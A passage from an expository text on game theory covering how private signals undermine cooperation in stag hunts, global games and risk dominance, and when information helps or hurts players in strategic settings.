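Universal defection is an equilibrium, because defecting is the best reply to a defector in both tables. Suppose there were another equilibrium, in which at least one country cooperates at some signals. Let x\* be the lowest signal at which either country cooperates. It cannot be below t, because there countries are certain they are in the prisoner's dilemma and defect.

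Now consider the country that cooperates at x\*. The other country defects at every signal below x\*, and by A1 its signal is below x\* with probability greater than b/(w + b). The probability φ that it cooperates is therefore less than w/(w + b), which is q. Cooperating yields φW. Defecting yields φ(W − b) + (1 − φ)w in the stag hunt, and at least as much if the game might be the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is better by at least

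(1 − φ)w − φb

which is positive whenever φ is below q. So the country would rather defect at x\*, although x\* was supposed to be a signal at which it cooperates. There can be no lowest cooperator, and hence no cooperators. If cooperation begins just above x\* and not exactly at it, the same argument works for a signal slightly above x\*, which is why A1 includes the margin.

With the original payoffs of the two-state game and the uniform signals of the example, a country at x\* can expect the other to cooperate at most half the time. If the other cooperates half the time in the stag hunt, cooperating yields 1 on average and defecting yields 1.5.

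The proof does not depend on how favorable the signals are. In the example, a country with a signal above ξ is certain that the game is a stag hunt, and a country with a signal above 2ξ is also certain that the other country is certain of this. Even when both signals are above 2ξ, both countries defect, although each would cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same.

Acharya and Ramsay give the First World War as an example of the kind of case they mean, in contrast to the Second, in which Germany did want to overturn the existing order. The example fits Jervis's history only loosely. On his account, the armies of 1914 were confident that offence had the advantage, and each side knew that the other thought so too. Their shared belief that they were in a prisoner's dilemma is enough to explain why they attacked, without any uncertainty about each other's beliefs. The theorem applies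 better to a hypothetical case in which both general staffs had privately concluded that trenches would hold, but neither knew what the other had concluded. They might then have attacked anyway.

### The chain of beliefs

A prisoner's dilemma can matter even to a country that has excellent news and knows it is not in one. Acharya and Ramsay show why, step by step, in their uniform example.

A country with a signal below −ξ is certain to defect. To cooperate, a country must therefore give a probability of at least q to the other's signal being above −ξ. The other's signal is spread evenly over a range of length 2ξ around its own, so its own signal must be at least −2ξ(1 − q). But the other country reasons in the same way, and will not cooperate unless *its* signal is at least −2ξ(1 − q). So the first country must give a probability of at least q to that as well, which calls for a still higher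 signal. After n further rounds, the lowest signal compatible with cooperation is

x_n = n·ξ(2q − 1) − 2ξ(1 − q)

If q is above one half, each round raises the requirement by ξ(2q − 1), and the rounds never stop. With q = 2/3, for example, each round adds ξ/3.

| Round n | Lowest signal at which a country might still cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67ξ |
| 1 | −0.33ξ |
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | ξ |
| 32 | 10ξ |
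| 302 | 100ξ |

A country whose signal is just over 10ξ passes every test through round 32 and fails at round 33. Better intelligence, which means a smaller ξ, doesn't prevent the failure. If ξ shrinks to a tenth of its size, the same signal equals ten times as many units of ξ, so the country passes about ten times as many tests before it fails one.

The argument has the same structure as the one for the electronic mail game in the first section, where two computers keep confirming each other's messages until a message gets lost. Rubinstein (1989) devised that game in *The Electronic Mail Game* to show how far a large but finite number of statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" can be from common knowledge.

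Say that each message gets lost with probability ε. A player whose latest message brought no confirmation knows that something went wrong, but not what. Either her own message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was her own is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

which is always more than one half. So she thinks it more likely than not that the other player is one step behind her. A player 1 who knows that conditions are bad does not attack. Nor does a player 2 who has received nothing, as long as conditions were likely enough to be bad in the first place. Each later type then declines to attack because the type one step behind probably declines too, and a failed attack costs more than a successful one gains.

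More reliable computers make the exchange longer but leave this doubt almost unchanged. The exchange ends only when a message goes missing, so a player who has to decide always knows that an error has just happened, however rare errors are. A follow-up paper, *Faulty Communication*, finds that players still fail to coordinate when the messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet in public but never all together.

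### Two states are not enough

This kind of chain does not arise when there are only two states and two possible signals. In the two-state game with p = 0.6, suppose each government receives its own laboratory report on which game it is in. The reports are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The most cooperative equilibrium then depends on how accurate the reports are.

| Accuracy of each report | Most cooperative equilibrium |
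|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Both cooperate whatever their reports |
| Between 60% and 78% | Both always defect |
| 78% or more | Each cooperates after a stag hunt report |

Governments can ignore reports that are barely better than a coin toss, since even a government with bad news gives the stag hunt a probability of at least one half. Once the reports are more than 60 per cent accurate, a government with bad news defects. A government with good news should then cooperate only if the other is likely enough to have good news too, which requires an accuracy of about 78 per cent. At 80 per cent, a government whose report indicates a stag hunt can infer a 71 per cent chance that the other's report does too. Cooperating then yields 1.86 and defecting 1.77.

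Private signals of middling accuracy can destroy cooperation in the two-state game, but more accurate signals restore it. Acharya and Ramsay's theorem does not apply here, because no signal makes a government certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Also, when signals are 80 per cent accurate, a government with good news sees only a 29 per cent chance that the other has worse news. The theorem needs a continuum of states or some other long chain of signals, in which almost every type has a slightly more worried neighbour.

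Even a long chain of signals does not rule out cooperation if a country at each signal thinks the other is unlikely to have a lower one. Another of Acharya and Ramsay's examples has states −1, 0, 1, 2, …, each half as likely as the one before. A country's signal equals the state with probability r and is otherwise one too high. With the two-state game's payoffs, this example meets their condition only if r is between 1/2 and 2/3. If r is 0.9, a country with a signal of 2 sees only a 16 per cent chance that the other has a lower one, and there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate at every signal from 2 upwards. Acharya and Ramsay avoid this by making b small enough for whatever r they choose. The claim that precision doesn't matter holds for their continuous examples, where a country always has a one-half chance of being the more optimistic of the two.

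### When cooperation survives

The comparison of b with w decides the matter in the continuous examples. Acharya and Ramsay give a case with W = 12, w = 4, a = 4 and b = 8, in which both countries observe s with an independent error of up to ξ. Here q is only 1/3, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant in the stag hunt. The thresholds x_n of the uniform example would now fall with every round, and the argument against cooperation never gets going. There is an equilibrium in which both countries cooperate above a cutoff of

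(1 − 2/√3)ξ

or about −0.15ξ. (The paper prints a plus sign in this formula, but a country at that higher signal would strictly prefer to cooperate, so it cannot be the cutoff.) A country at −0.15ξ gives the stag hunt a probability of only 42 per cent and is still willing to take the chance.

Jervis had earlier argued that states are more likely to cooperate if mutual cooperation brings more benefit, being exploited does less harm, exploiting others brings less gain, or mutual hostility does more harm. In the stag hunt, the first and third of these raise b, and the other two lower w. Jervis put most weight on the harm from being exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it could still act once an enemy's aims were clear, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait. The model adds a threshold to this account.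 If cooperating with a defector in the two-state game yielded 0.5 instead of −1, w would be 0.5, q would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and the theorem would no longer apply. A smaller improvement, such as to −0.5, would leave q at 0.6 and would not change the result in the uniform example.

The model's least realistic feature is that its payoffs stay the same however far s rises above 0. On Jervis's account, a strong enough defence makes an attack much less dangerous to a state that has kept its forces at home, so w should fall as s rises. It would eventually drop below b and might even become negative, in which case a country would do better to cooperate even with a defector. Acharya and Ramsay's countries can never receive a signal that they are in that situation, so fear spreads from the prisoner's dilemma to higher values of s, and no confidence spreads down from very high values to counter it.

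### Global games

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, had already studied games in which both can happen. A *global game* is one in which chance draws the payoffs from a whole class of games, and each player observes the result with a small private error. The two spirals in Baliga and Sjöström's model of private hostility work in much the same way, but in a global game the players are uncertain about a common fact.

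Morris and Shin explain the method in *Global Games* (2000) with the investment game that Awaya and Krishna later used. A player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 otherwise. When θ is above 1, investing is best whatever the other player does, and when θ is below 0, investing is never best. When θ is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt with w = 1 − θ and b = θ. Each player sees θ plus an independent, normally distributed error.

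Suppose the other player invests only above a signal of 1, where investing is sure to be right. A player with a signal slightly below 1 thinks the other's signal is quite likely to be above 1, so she should invest too. That makes it safe to invest at somewhat lower signals, and so on. If the difference between the two players' errors has a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal above which a player must invest falls from 1 to 0.88, then 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69. The signal below which she must not invest rises from 0 to 0.12, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.31, and both sequences converge to 1/2.

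A player whose signal is exactly at a shared cutoff thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. She therefore expects a payoff of θ − 1/2 from investing, which is zero at θ = 1/2, the point where investing becomes risk-dominant. Carlsson and van Damme prove more generally that, in games with two players and two actions, ruling out actions that cannot be best leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the signal errors shrink towards zero.

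Both players may know a great deal and still fail to invest. Suppose each sees a signal of 2/5. Morris and Shin show that if the errors are small enough, each player can be almost sure that θ is above 1/5, almost sure that the other is almost sure of this, and so on for any finite number of levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 1/5, both could invest in equilibrium, but without that common knowledge neither invests. The players lack *common p-belief*, which requires that everyone gives an event a probability of at least p, gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In this game, for any p above one half, no statement of the form "θ is at least x" is ever common p-belief, however small the errors.

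van Damme and Carlsson apply the idea to Rousseau's hunters in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993). Let a full share of the stag be worth 1 and the hares a hunter could catch alone be worth x, which each hunter estimates by looking around the forest. If x is above 1, nobody bothers with the stag. A hunter who puts x slightly below 1 expects that some companion has seen more hares and will leave, so he leaves too. With two hunters, this reasoning stops at x = 1/2. If there are n hunters and the stag escapes unless all of them stay, it stops at 1/n, so ten hunters give up the stag for hares worth barely a tenth as much. van Damme and Carlsson speak of the "remote influence" of forests so full of hares, or so empty, that a hunter's choice is obvious.

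### How far risk dominance can be trusted

Risk dominance settles the outcome only if the players think each action could turn out to be dominant. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, cooperation is never dominant, so even in their case with b = 8, universal defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative one.

The signals must also concern the same thing. If each hunter may stumble on an unusually fat hare, independently of the others and with probability ε, a hunter who has not found one learns nothing about his companions. With n hunters, cooperation is possible as long as (1 − ε)^(n − 1) is at least x, the value of an ordinary hare. Two hunters with ε = 0.05 can still hunt the stag when ordinary hares are worth 0.9, far above the cutoff of 1/2 in the version with a common x. Ten such hunters cannot, because the chance that all nine companions stay is only 63 per cent. Carlsson and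 van Damme think the right kind of uncertainty to assume depends on the case.

The result also depends heavily on each player being equally likely to be the more or the less optimistic one. Acharya and Ramsay argue that the special role of risk dominance comes from the symmetry of the signals in van Damme and Carlsson's approach. In the electronic mail game, for example, if half of all messages got lost, a player would see a two-thirds chance that the other was a step behind, and nobody would attack even if a failed attack lost only 60 per cent of what a successful one gained.

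The argument partly holds with more players or more actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, provided actions are strategic complements. But which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors that an observer is unlikely to know.

Public information is a more practical difficulty because something like a published test result gives both governments the same news and lets each be confident about what the other believes. In the slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge the criticism that the single outcome depends on how precise private signals are compared with public ones, and that public information such as market prices can bring back several equilibria. They also raise the worry that nobody may know what the theory's noisy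 signals represent in real life.

### Do people reason this far?

The obvious objection is that no general or minister works through 33 rounds of "they may think that we think". A country that checked the conditions only up to n = 10 would find a reason to defect only if its signal was below 2.67ξ, so two such countries with higher signals might well cooperate. van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters, who gave no thought even to the next day, with much less rationality than their proof requires.

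Acharya and Ramsay reply that the layers are a metaphor for leaders' fears about how their counterparts see them. The metaphor is reasonable, but it doesn't support the theorem's claim about every signal. A leader with a vague fear of being misread might defect after mildly good news and cooperate after very good news.

Morris and Shin point out that a player in the two-player game can reach the equilibrium by assuming the other is equally likely to take either action and choosing the best response. In the stag hunt of the two-state game, a player following this rule defects, without any layers of reasoning about what the other player believes. A player who has learned from experience or is merely cautious could behave as the theory predicts without having followed the proof.

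That removes the need for superhuman reasoning, but it doesn't explain why a player should treat the other's choice as a coin toss. Doing so is natural for a player who is at the cutoff between two actions and has no idea which side of it the other is on. A government that is certain the game is a stag hunt, and certain that its neighbour is too, has less reason to do so. The case for the theory is therefore strongest near the cutoff and weakest where Acharya and Ramsay's conclusion is most striking. Laboratory tests of global games, which a later section covers, give some idea of what people do instead.

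### What happens when information is more alike

Cooperation can fail because neither player can be sure what the other has seen. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that giving players more similar information helps under one meaning of "similar", but not necessarily under the most familiar one, correlation.

Their example is a bank run by two depositors. The payoffs are those of the investment game, with staying in place of investing and running in place of not investing. The bank's health θ is 3/2, 1/2 or −1/2, and each depositor sees an imperfect signal of it with the same three possible values. In the worst equilibrium, a depositor stays only after the best signal. This equilibrium exists only if a depositor who sees the middle signal thinks the other is likely enough to have seen the middle or worst signal, and therefore to run.

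Raising the correlation between the depositors' signals can stop the run from being an equilibrium. Suppose it becomes less common for one depositor to see the best signal while the other sees the worst. Each depositor's own information stays the same if middle signals are paired more often with best and worst ones and less often with each other. These changes raise the correlation, but a depositor with the middle signal now thinks the other is less likely to have the middle or worst signal, so she is less inclined to run. Her choice depends on what she believes about the other depositor after seeing her own signal, rather than on how well the signals match overall.

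Basak and colleagues therefore define similarity in terms of those beliefs. One information structure has a higher *concentration along the diagonal* than another if each player's own information is equally good in both, but a player with any given signal thinks it more likely that the others have the same signal and less likely that they have any particular different one. They prove that increasing this concentration enlarges the set of symmetric equilibria in which no player randomises, in every game of a broad class of two-action coordination games, and that no other change in the joint pattern of signals does so in all of them. This result applies when each player's signal is her own private value. In games with a shared unknown state, a weaker condition, roughly that signals are more likely to be close together, enlarges the set of equilibria with a cutoff.

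In the example of the two laboratories, both governments always defect at p = 0.6 when each report is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. Now suppose each report is just as accurate, but there is some chance that both governments have unknowingly received the same one. Once that chance is more than about 35 per cent, a government with a stag hunt report can be confident enough that the other has one too, and cooperating after such a report becomes an equilibrium.

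Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and in other games the new equilibria can be bad. Basak and colleagues mention the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, when many depositors had been reading the same things on Twitter. A regulator should want depositors' information to be less alike if it expects them to settle on the equilibrium with the largest run, and more alike if it expects the smallest.

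## When finding out helps and when it hurts

In the cases covered so far of the two-state game at p = 0.6, learning about the state has only hurt the players. Telling one player the state openly cuts both players' best payoff from 3 to 1, and so do private reports that are right 70 per cent of the time. One would not expect this from decision theory, because a person acting alone never loses by receiving free information.

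### A person acting alone

Suppose player 2 faces a machine that always cooperates. If he does not know the state, he cooperates too and gets 3, since defecting would give him 2.8 on average. If he learns the state before choosing, he cooperates in the stag hunt and defects in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives him 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 on average.

The general argument compares the best he can do without a signal and with one:

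max over a of Σ P(state) × u(a, state) ≤ Σ P(signal) × [max over a of Σ P(state | signal) × u(a, state)]

On the left side he picks a single action for all signals, while on the right he picks the best action for each signal. He can still pick the same action every time, so the right side cannot be smaller. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation".

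Philosophers call this Good's principle, after I. J. Good, who set it out in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). The principle assumes that the information costs nothing, that the person's preferences will not change, and that he will update by Bayes' rule and then choose what is best for him.

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody, whatever their payoffs. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state his answer in terms of *garbling*, which means replacing each signal with one chosen at random by a rule that does not depend on the state. One source is at least as good as another in every one-person decision exactly when garbling its signals can reproduce the other's. For example, if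 a laboratory is right 80 per cent of the time, a clerk who reverses one in six of its reports at random makes them right 70 per cent of the time, so everyone should prefer it to a laboratory that is right 70 per cent of the time. If neither source is a garbling of the other, some people will do better with one and some with the other.

### The step that fails

The payoff u(a, state) is the same on both sides of the inequality. That is correct if player 2 faces a machine, but a human opponent who knows that player 2 has read the report may act differently, and then the payoffs on the two sides differ. Player 2 can still ignore the report, but he cannot make her believe that he will.

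*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* describes competitors as part of a decision maker's environment and notes that an experiment on nature can change what they do. States and actions may then no longer be independent, which philosophers call *act-state dependence*. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had already shown in 1971 that information can reduce welfare because other people respond to it.

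Wheeler's everyday example is George Akerlof's market for used cars. A dealer knows which cars are bad, and a buyer who knows this may refuse to buy any car at all. Dealers usually solve the problem by certifying their cars and offering a warranty, which shares some of what they know with the buyer. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

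### The two-state game completed

If both players publicly learn the state before choosing, they can cooperate in the stag hunt and get 3 each, but in the prisoner's dilemma both defect and get 1 each. When the probability of the stag hunt is p = 0.6, each player's expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2.

In the other case, player 2 secretly learns the state, while player 1 cooperates, still believing that neither of them knows it. This puts player 1 in the machine's position. Player 2 cooperates in the stag hunt and defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so his expected payoff is 3.4, while hers is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−1), or 1.4. This is not strictly an equilibrium, because her action is a best reply to a plan he is not following.

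| Who learns the state | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Both, publicly | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Player 2, openly | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2, secretly | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Player 1 loses 1.6 when Player 2 secretly learns the state. She would lose even more if she found out that he knew, because they would then be in the open case, where each gets 1.

Publishing the test result gives each player 1 + 2p. Without it, the players cooperate and get 3 each if p is at least 1/2, but get only 1 each if p is lower. Publishing the result therefore hurts both players when the stag hunt is the more likely state and helps both when it is not. At p = 0.4, it raises each payoff from 1 to 1.8.

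Player 2 needs to hide his knowledge only when p is between 1/2 and 2/3. For any p of at least 1/2, if he knows secretly, his expected payoff is 4 − p and player 1's is 4p − 1. When p is at least 2/3, the payoffs are the same if he knows openly, because player 1 cooperates even though she can foresee what he will do.

A public report that is sometimes wrong can hurt players more than a fully accurate one. The next table compares a player who faces the machine with two players who both hear the same report, again at p = 0.6.

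| Accuracy of the report | Player facing a machine that cooperates | Each of two players who hear it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.08 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.12 |
| 100% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The lone player's payoff rises steadily as the report becomes more accurate, as Blackwell's theorem implies. The pair can ignore a report that is right no more than 60 per cent of the time, just as they could with private reports. Above that level, their payoff drops to about 2.04 because they defect after bad news. It then recovers slightly as accuracy rises further, because a more accurate report gives fewer false alarms when the game is a stag hunt.

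### Which equilibria to compare

All these figures assume that the players reach the best equilibrium available to them. A different assumption can change whether learning the state helps or hurts. Mutual defection, for example, is an equilibrium regardless of who knows the state, and it always gives each player a payoff of 1. If the players are sure to end up there, learning the state neither helps nor hurts them.

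Information can even look helpful at p = 0.6. Suppose each player thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium. If neither knows the state, each needs to be 91 per cent confident that the other will cooperate, so both defect and get 1. If the state is announced publicly, each needs to be only two-thirds confident in the stag hunt, so both cooperate there, and their average payoff over the two states is 2.2.

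In other games, finding out hurts both players whichever equilibria one compares. Suppose two people each guess the colour of a hidden card, which is equally likely to be red or black. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2, whether they are right or wrong. If they guess differently, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither has seen the card, they do best to guess differently, which gives each an expected $3. Even in the equilibrium where both guess at random, each expects $2.50. If both see the card, each does better by naming its true colour, whatever the other does, so each gets only $2.

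### Would they agree not to look?

At p = 0.6, both players in the two-state game prefer that nobody learn the state. Whether they can both stay uninformed depends on whether each can see the other checking the state.

Suppose each player can secretly look to see whether their interests align or conflict. If the other player stays ignorant and cooperates, looking raises a player's payoff from 3 to 3.4. If the other player looks and acts on the result, looking gives 2.2, while staying ignorant gives at most 1.6. Looking is better in both cases, so the decision to look is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players look and get 2.2 each instead of the 3 they would get if both stayed ignorant and cooperated.

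If each player can see whether the other looks, a player who looks alone gets 1, because the other will defect. If both look, each gets 2.2, and if both abstain, each gets 3. Abstaining is then the best reply to abstaining, and it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other is at least 37.5 per cent likely to do the same. An agreement between the two governments not to test the weapon would therefore be much safer if each could inspect the other's laboratories. In the experiments in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, people sometimes turned down free information for reasons of this kind.

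### Neyman's objection

Abraham Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that examples like the open row of the table do not show that information hurts anyone, because they compare equilibria of two games that differ in what player 1 knows as well as in what player 2 knows. He proposed comparing the two situations within one larger game. He proved that in such a game, a player who receives better information cannot be worse off in equilibrium if everyone else's information stays the same.

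The two-state game can serve as a test. Let chance decide, with probability r, whether player 2 sees the state. Player 1 knows r but not whether he has seen it. If she expects him to cooperate except when he knows that the game is the prisoner's dilemma, her expected payoffs at p = 0.6 are

Cooperate: 3 − 1.6r

Defect: 2.8 − 1.2r

Player 1 cooperates if r is at most 1/2, in which case player 2 gets 3.4 if he is informed and 3 if he is not. If r is above 1/2, she defects, and player 2 gets 1 whether or not he has seen the state. Within the larger game, having the information therefore never lowers player 2's payoff, which is consistent with Neyman's theorem. The secret row of the table corresponds to r = 0 with a player 2 who happens to know the state, and the open row corresponds to r = 1.

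The calculation also shows that the harm comes from player 1's suspicion. If player 1 thinks it more likely than not that player 2 has seen something, player 2 loses the cooperation and gets only 1, even if he has seen nothing.

Neyman's argument identifies the cause of the harm, but it doesn't always show a player what to do. When a government builds a laboratory in full view of its neighbour, the decision that gets it the test results also moves r from 0 to 1. It can't get the results without raising suspicion, so the right comparison for that decision is between 3 and 1. The theorem is more useful to a government that can learn secretly, or one that its neighbour already suspects.

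### Liu's games

The philosopher Hailin Liu separates knowledge from openness in the same way in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*. The payoffs in Liu's first three games match those in Osborne's example of the safe and the trusting action once, when player 1 plays safe, player 2 gets 1 from a suitable specialised action and 2/3 from the compromise.

| What player 2 knows | What player 1 believes | Player 2's payoff |
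|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the state | That he knows nothing | 2 |
| The state | That he knows the state | 1 |
| The state | That he knows nothing | 3 |

If player 2 could choose beforehand, he would prefer learning in secret to staying ignorant, and staying ignorant to learning openly. Liu attributes the negative value of information in the open case to act-state dependence, meaning that player 2 changes the probability that player 1 will trust him by choosing to be informed. When she holds a false belief about what he knows, his choice no longer changes that probability, and the information has a positive value again. In Osborne's table, he then gains at her expense, since she trusts him and gets 0.

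Liu agrees with Neyman up to this point, but then considers players who have a range of probabilities instead of a single prior and follow the worst-case rule. In his example of such a game, player 1 does worse with more information when player 2 knows she has it. Unlike a player with a single prior, she also prefers to have less information when player 2 does not know.

Liu's explanation is *dilation*, in which a range of probabilities widens whatever one learns. Suppose a woman tosses a fair coin and a bent one, and knows only that the bent one lands heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance that the two coins match is exactly one half, however bent the second coin is. Now she sees that the fair coin landed heads. The coins match only if the bent one landed heads too, so the probability of a match could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The range is the same if the fair coin lands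 tails.

She is offered a choice between a sure 0.8 and a bet that pays 2 if the coins match. Before looking at the fair coin, she values the bet at 1 and takes it. After looking, she values the bet at its worst case, 0.2, and takes the sure 0.8, whichever side the coin shows. Judged by her initial valuation, the free look leaves her 0.2 worse off, even though she has no opponent. Wheeler uses dilation to argue that information can have negative value outside games too.

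This failure differs from the earlier one. Nobody is reacting to her, and she is free to ignore the coin, but once she has seen it she no longer wants to. Looking would not hurt her if she could commit beforehand to taking the bet. The problem also cannot arise when the information resolves all the uncertainty. In the two-state game, for example, a cautious player who thinks p lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and faces a cooperator can guarantee 3 without knowing the state. If he secretly learns the state, he gets 3 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

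### Games in which everyone gains

In some games, better information causes none of these problems except the one with ambiguity. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, found that better information benefits every player if, with that information, only one combination of payoffs is Pareto efficient. A combination is Pareto efficient if nobody could get more without someone else getting less. When there is only one, the same plans give every player their highest possible payoff.

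Under that condition, u is an equilibrium payoff, because no plans give any player more and so nobody can gain by leaving the plans that produce u. No equilibrium with coarser information gives anybody more either. Players with better information can always act as if they had less, so every payoff that was possible with coarser information is still possible and must lie at or below u.

Suppose two relief convoys each choose between two mountain roads, one of which is blocked, and each convoy gains 1 only if both take the open road. The northern road is open with probability 0.6. If neither convoy knows which road is open, each can expect 0.6 if both go north. If both know, each can get 1. The convoys always get the same payoff, so only one payoff combination can be efficient.

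The two-state game fails the condition. When the players know the state, they could cooperate in both states and get 3 each. Alternatively, player 2 could defect in the prisoner's dilemma while player 1 cooperates, in which case player 2 gets 3.4 on average and player 1 gets 1.4 at p = 0.6. Neither combination is better for both players.

The theorem guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but not that the players will reach it. Two hunters who know they are in a stag hunt meet the theorem's condition, with u equal to 3 for each, but they may still both defect and get 1 each.

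Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. If a set of payoff combinations is convex, bounded and flat-sided, and more than one combination in it is efficient, then some game has that set as its possible payoffs (allowing for averages) and has a player who strictly prefers an equilibrium with coarser information to *every* equilibrium with finer information. The harm therefore cannot be due to an unlucky choice among the equilibria with finer information. But the converse only guarantees that such a game exists. Information does not hurt someone in every game with several efficient combinations. In the two-state game at p = 0.4, for example, public news helps both players.

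### Why zero-sum games are different

In a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are completely opposed, better information never leaves a player worse off, even if the opponent knows the player has it.

Part of the reason is that a finite zero-sum game has only one equilibrium payoff, called its *value*, so we don't have to choose which equilibria to compare. The value is also the most that player 1 can guarantee herself whatever player 2 does. When she learns more, she keeps her old plans and gains new ones, while his plans stay the same, so what she can guarantee cannot fall. In the two-state game, player 1 could punish player 2 for his knowledge by withdrawing her cooperation, but an opponent in a zero-sum game has no cooperation to withdraw.

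Information can affect a player differently when the other player has it. Lehrer and Rosenberg's companion paper, *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003), contains an example. Each player chooses A or B, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if both choose A. In one of two equally likely states, player 2 also pays a dollar if both choose B. Player 1's expected winnings depend on who knows the state. Lehrer and Rosenberg solve three of the four cases, and the fourth, in which only player 2 knows the state, can be solved in the same way.

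| Who knows the state | Player 1's expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 |
| Only player 1 | 1/2 |
| Only player 2 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/4 |

Public news lowers player 1's payoff by a twelfth of a dollar, to 1/4, because player 2 now knows when he can safely choose B. Learning the news herself does not hurt her, since her payoff would fall just as far if only he knew.

The exception for zero-sum games holds only if the players share a common prior. Bassan and colleagues warned in their 1997 paper that even a small departure from zero-sum payoffs or from shared beliefs can lead players to reject information. Suppose two people can bet a dollar on a coin toss, and each thinks the coin is 90 per cent likely to land the way they bet. Each expects to gain 80 cents, so they bet. If someone shows them the result first, whoever would lose declines and both get nothing, so both would rather not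 see it beforehand. The paper also finds that information can do harm even in coordination games, where one would expect public news to help.

Lehrer and Rosenberg then consider an observer who cannot see the rules of a zero-sum game but knows its value under each possible information structure. Here an information structure sorts the states into groups, and a player learns which group contains the true state. They ask whether any pattern of values could prove that the players are not playing a Bayesian game.

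If both players always receive the same information, the value must be a sum of separate amounts, one for each group of states the players cannot tell apart. With four states, for example, learning to tell state 1 from state 2 must change the value by the same amount whether or not the players can also tell state 3 from state 4. Any pattern that meets this requirement comes from some zero-sum game, so more information can help player 1, then hurt her, then help her again, by amounts of any size.

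If only player 1 receives information, the only requirement is that finer information never lower her payoff. Separate amounts no longer need to add up, because player 2 has a single plan for all the states and adjusts it to everything player 1 might know. The theory therefore rules out very little. Lehrer and Rosenberg left open the corresponding question for games that are not zero-sum.

They also extend Blackwell's ranking to long repeated zero-sum games in which only one player receives signals. One source of signals is better for that player than another in all such games exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense, even though acting on a signal may reveal some of it to the opponent. When both players receive signals, the ranking must account for both players' signals together. The economist Marcin Pęski found the exact condition for games with finitely many states, and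 *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) studies the comparison in more general spaces.

*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) measures how far apart two information structures are by the largest difference they can make to the value of any zero-sum game. One consequence is that approximate knowledge is as good as common knowledge in these games. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, a dozen rounds of confirmation are not enough for an attack. Opponents in a zero-sum game do not need to rely on each other, so it matters little to them that the chain of "I know that you know" ends at some point.

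Outside zero-sum games, theorists have had to use weaker rankings of information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) summarises one by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. It considers all the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium if the players had at least the information described. Better information always makes this set smaller. In the two-state game at p = 0.6, the set includes cooperation in both states if the players have no information, but no longer includes it once either player has a report that is right more than 60 per cent of the time. This kind of ranking shows that information rules outcomes out, but not whether those outcomes were good.

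### Selling information and silence

An outsider who knows the state can make money from these effects. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) analyses such an outsider, called the "maven", who has information that matters to the players but does not take part in the game. The paper measures his power by the *inducible set*, which is all the outcomes he can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and characterises this set for two-person zero-sum games.

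In the two-state game, the maven can use this power to rule out cooperation but not to guarantee it. Universal defection is an equilibrium whatever the players know, so no message can make cooperation the only equilibrium. At p = 0.6, however, the maven can make defection the only equilibrium by openly telling one player the state.

He can do some good if the players can be trusted to choose the best equilibrium. At p = 0.4 they defect without news and get 1 each, while the full truth would give them an average of 1.8. Suppose instead that he commits to announcing "good news" in every stag hunt and in two thirds of prisoner's dilemmas. After that announcement, the probability of a stag hunt is one half, which is just enough for cooperation. He announces good news 80 per cent of the time, so each player expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6. Economists call this committed, selective disclosure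 *Bayesian persuasion*.

At p = 0.6, keeping Player 2 uninformed is worth more to Player 1 than learning the state is worth to Player 2. Secretly learning the state raises Player 2's payoff from 3 to 3.4, so he would give up as much as 0.4 to do so. Player 1 would give up as much as 1.6 to prevent it.

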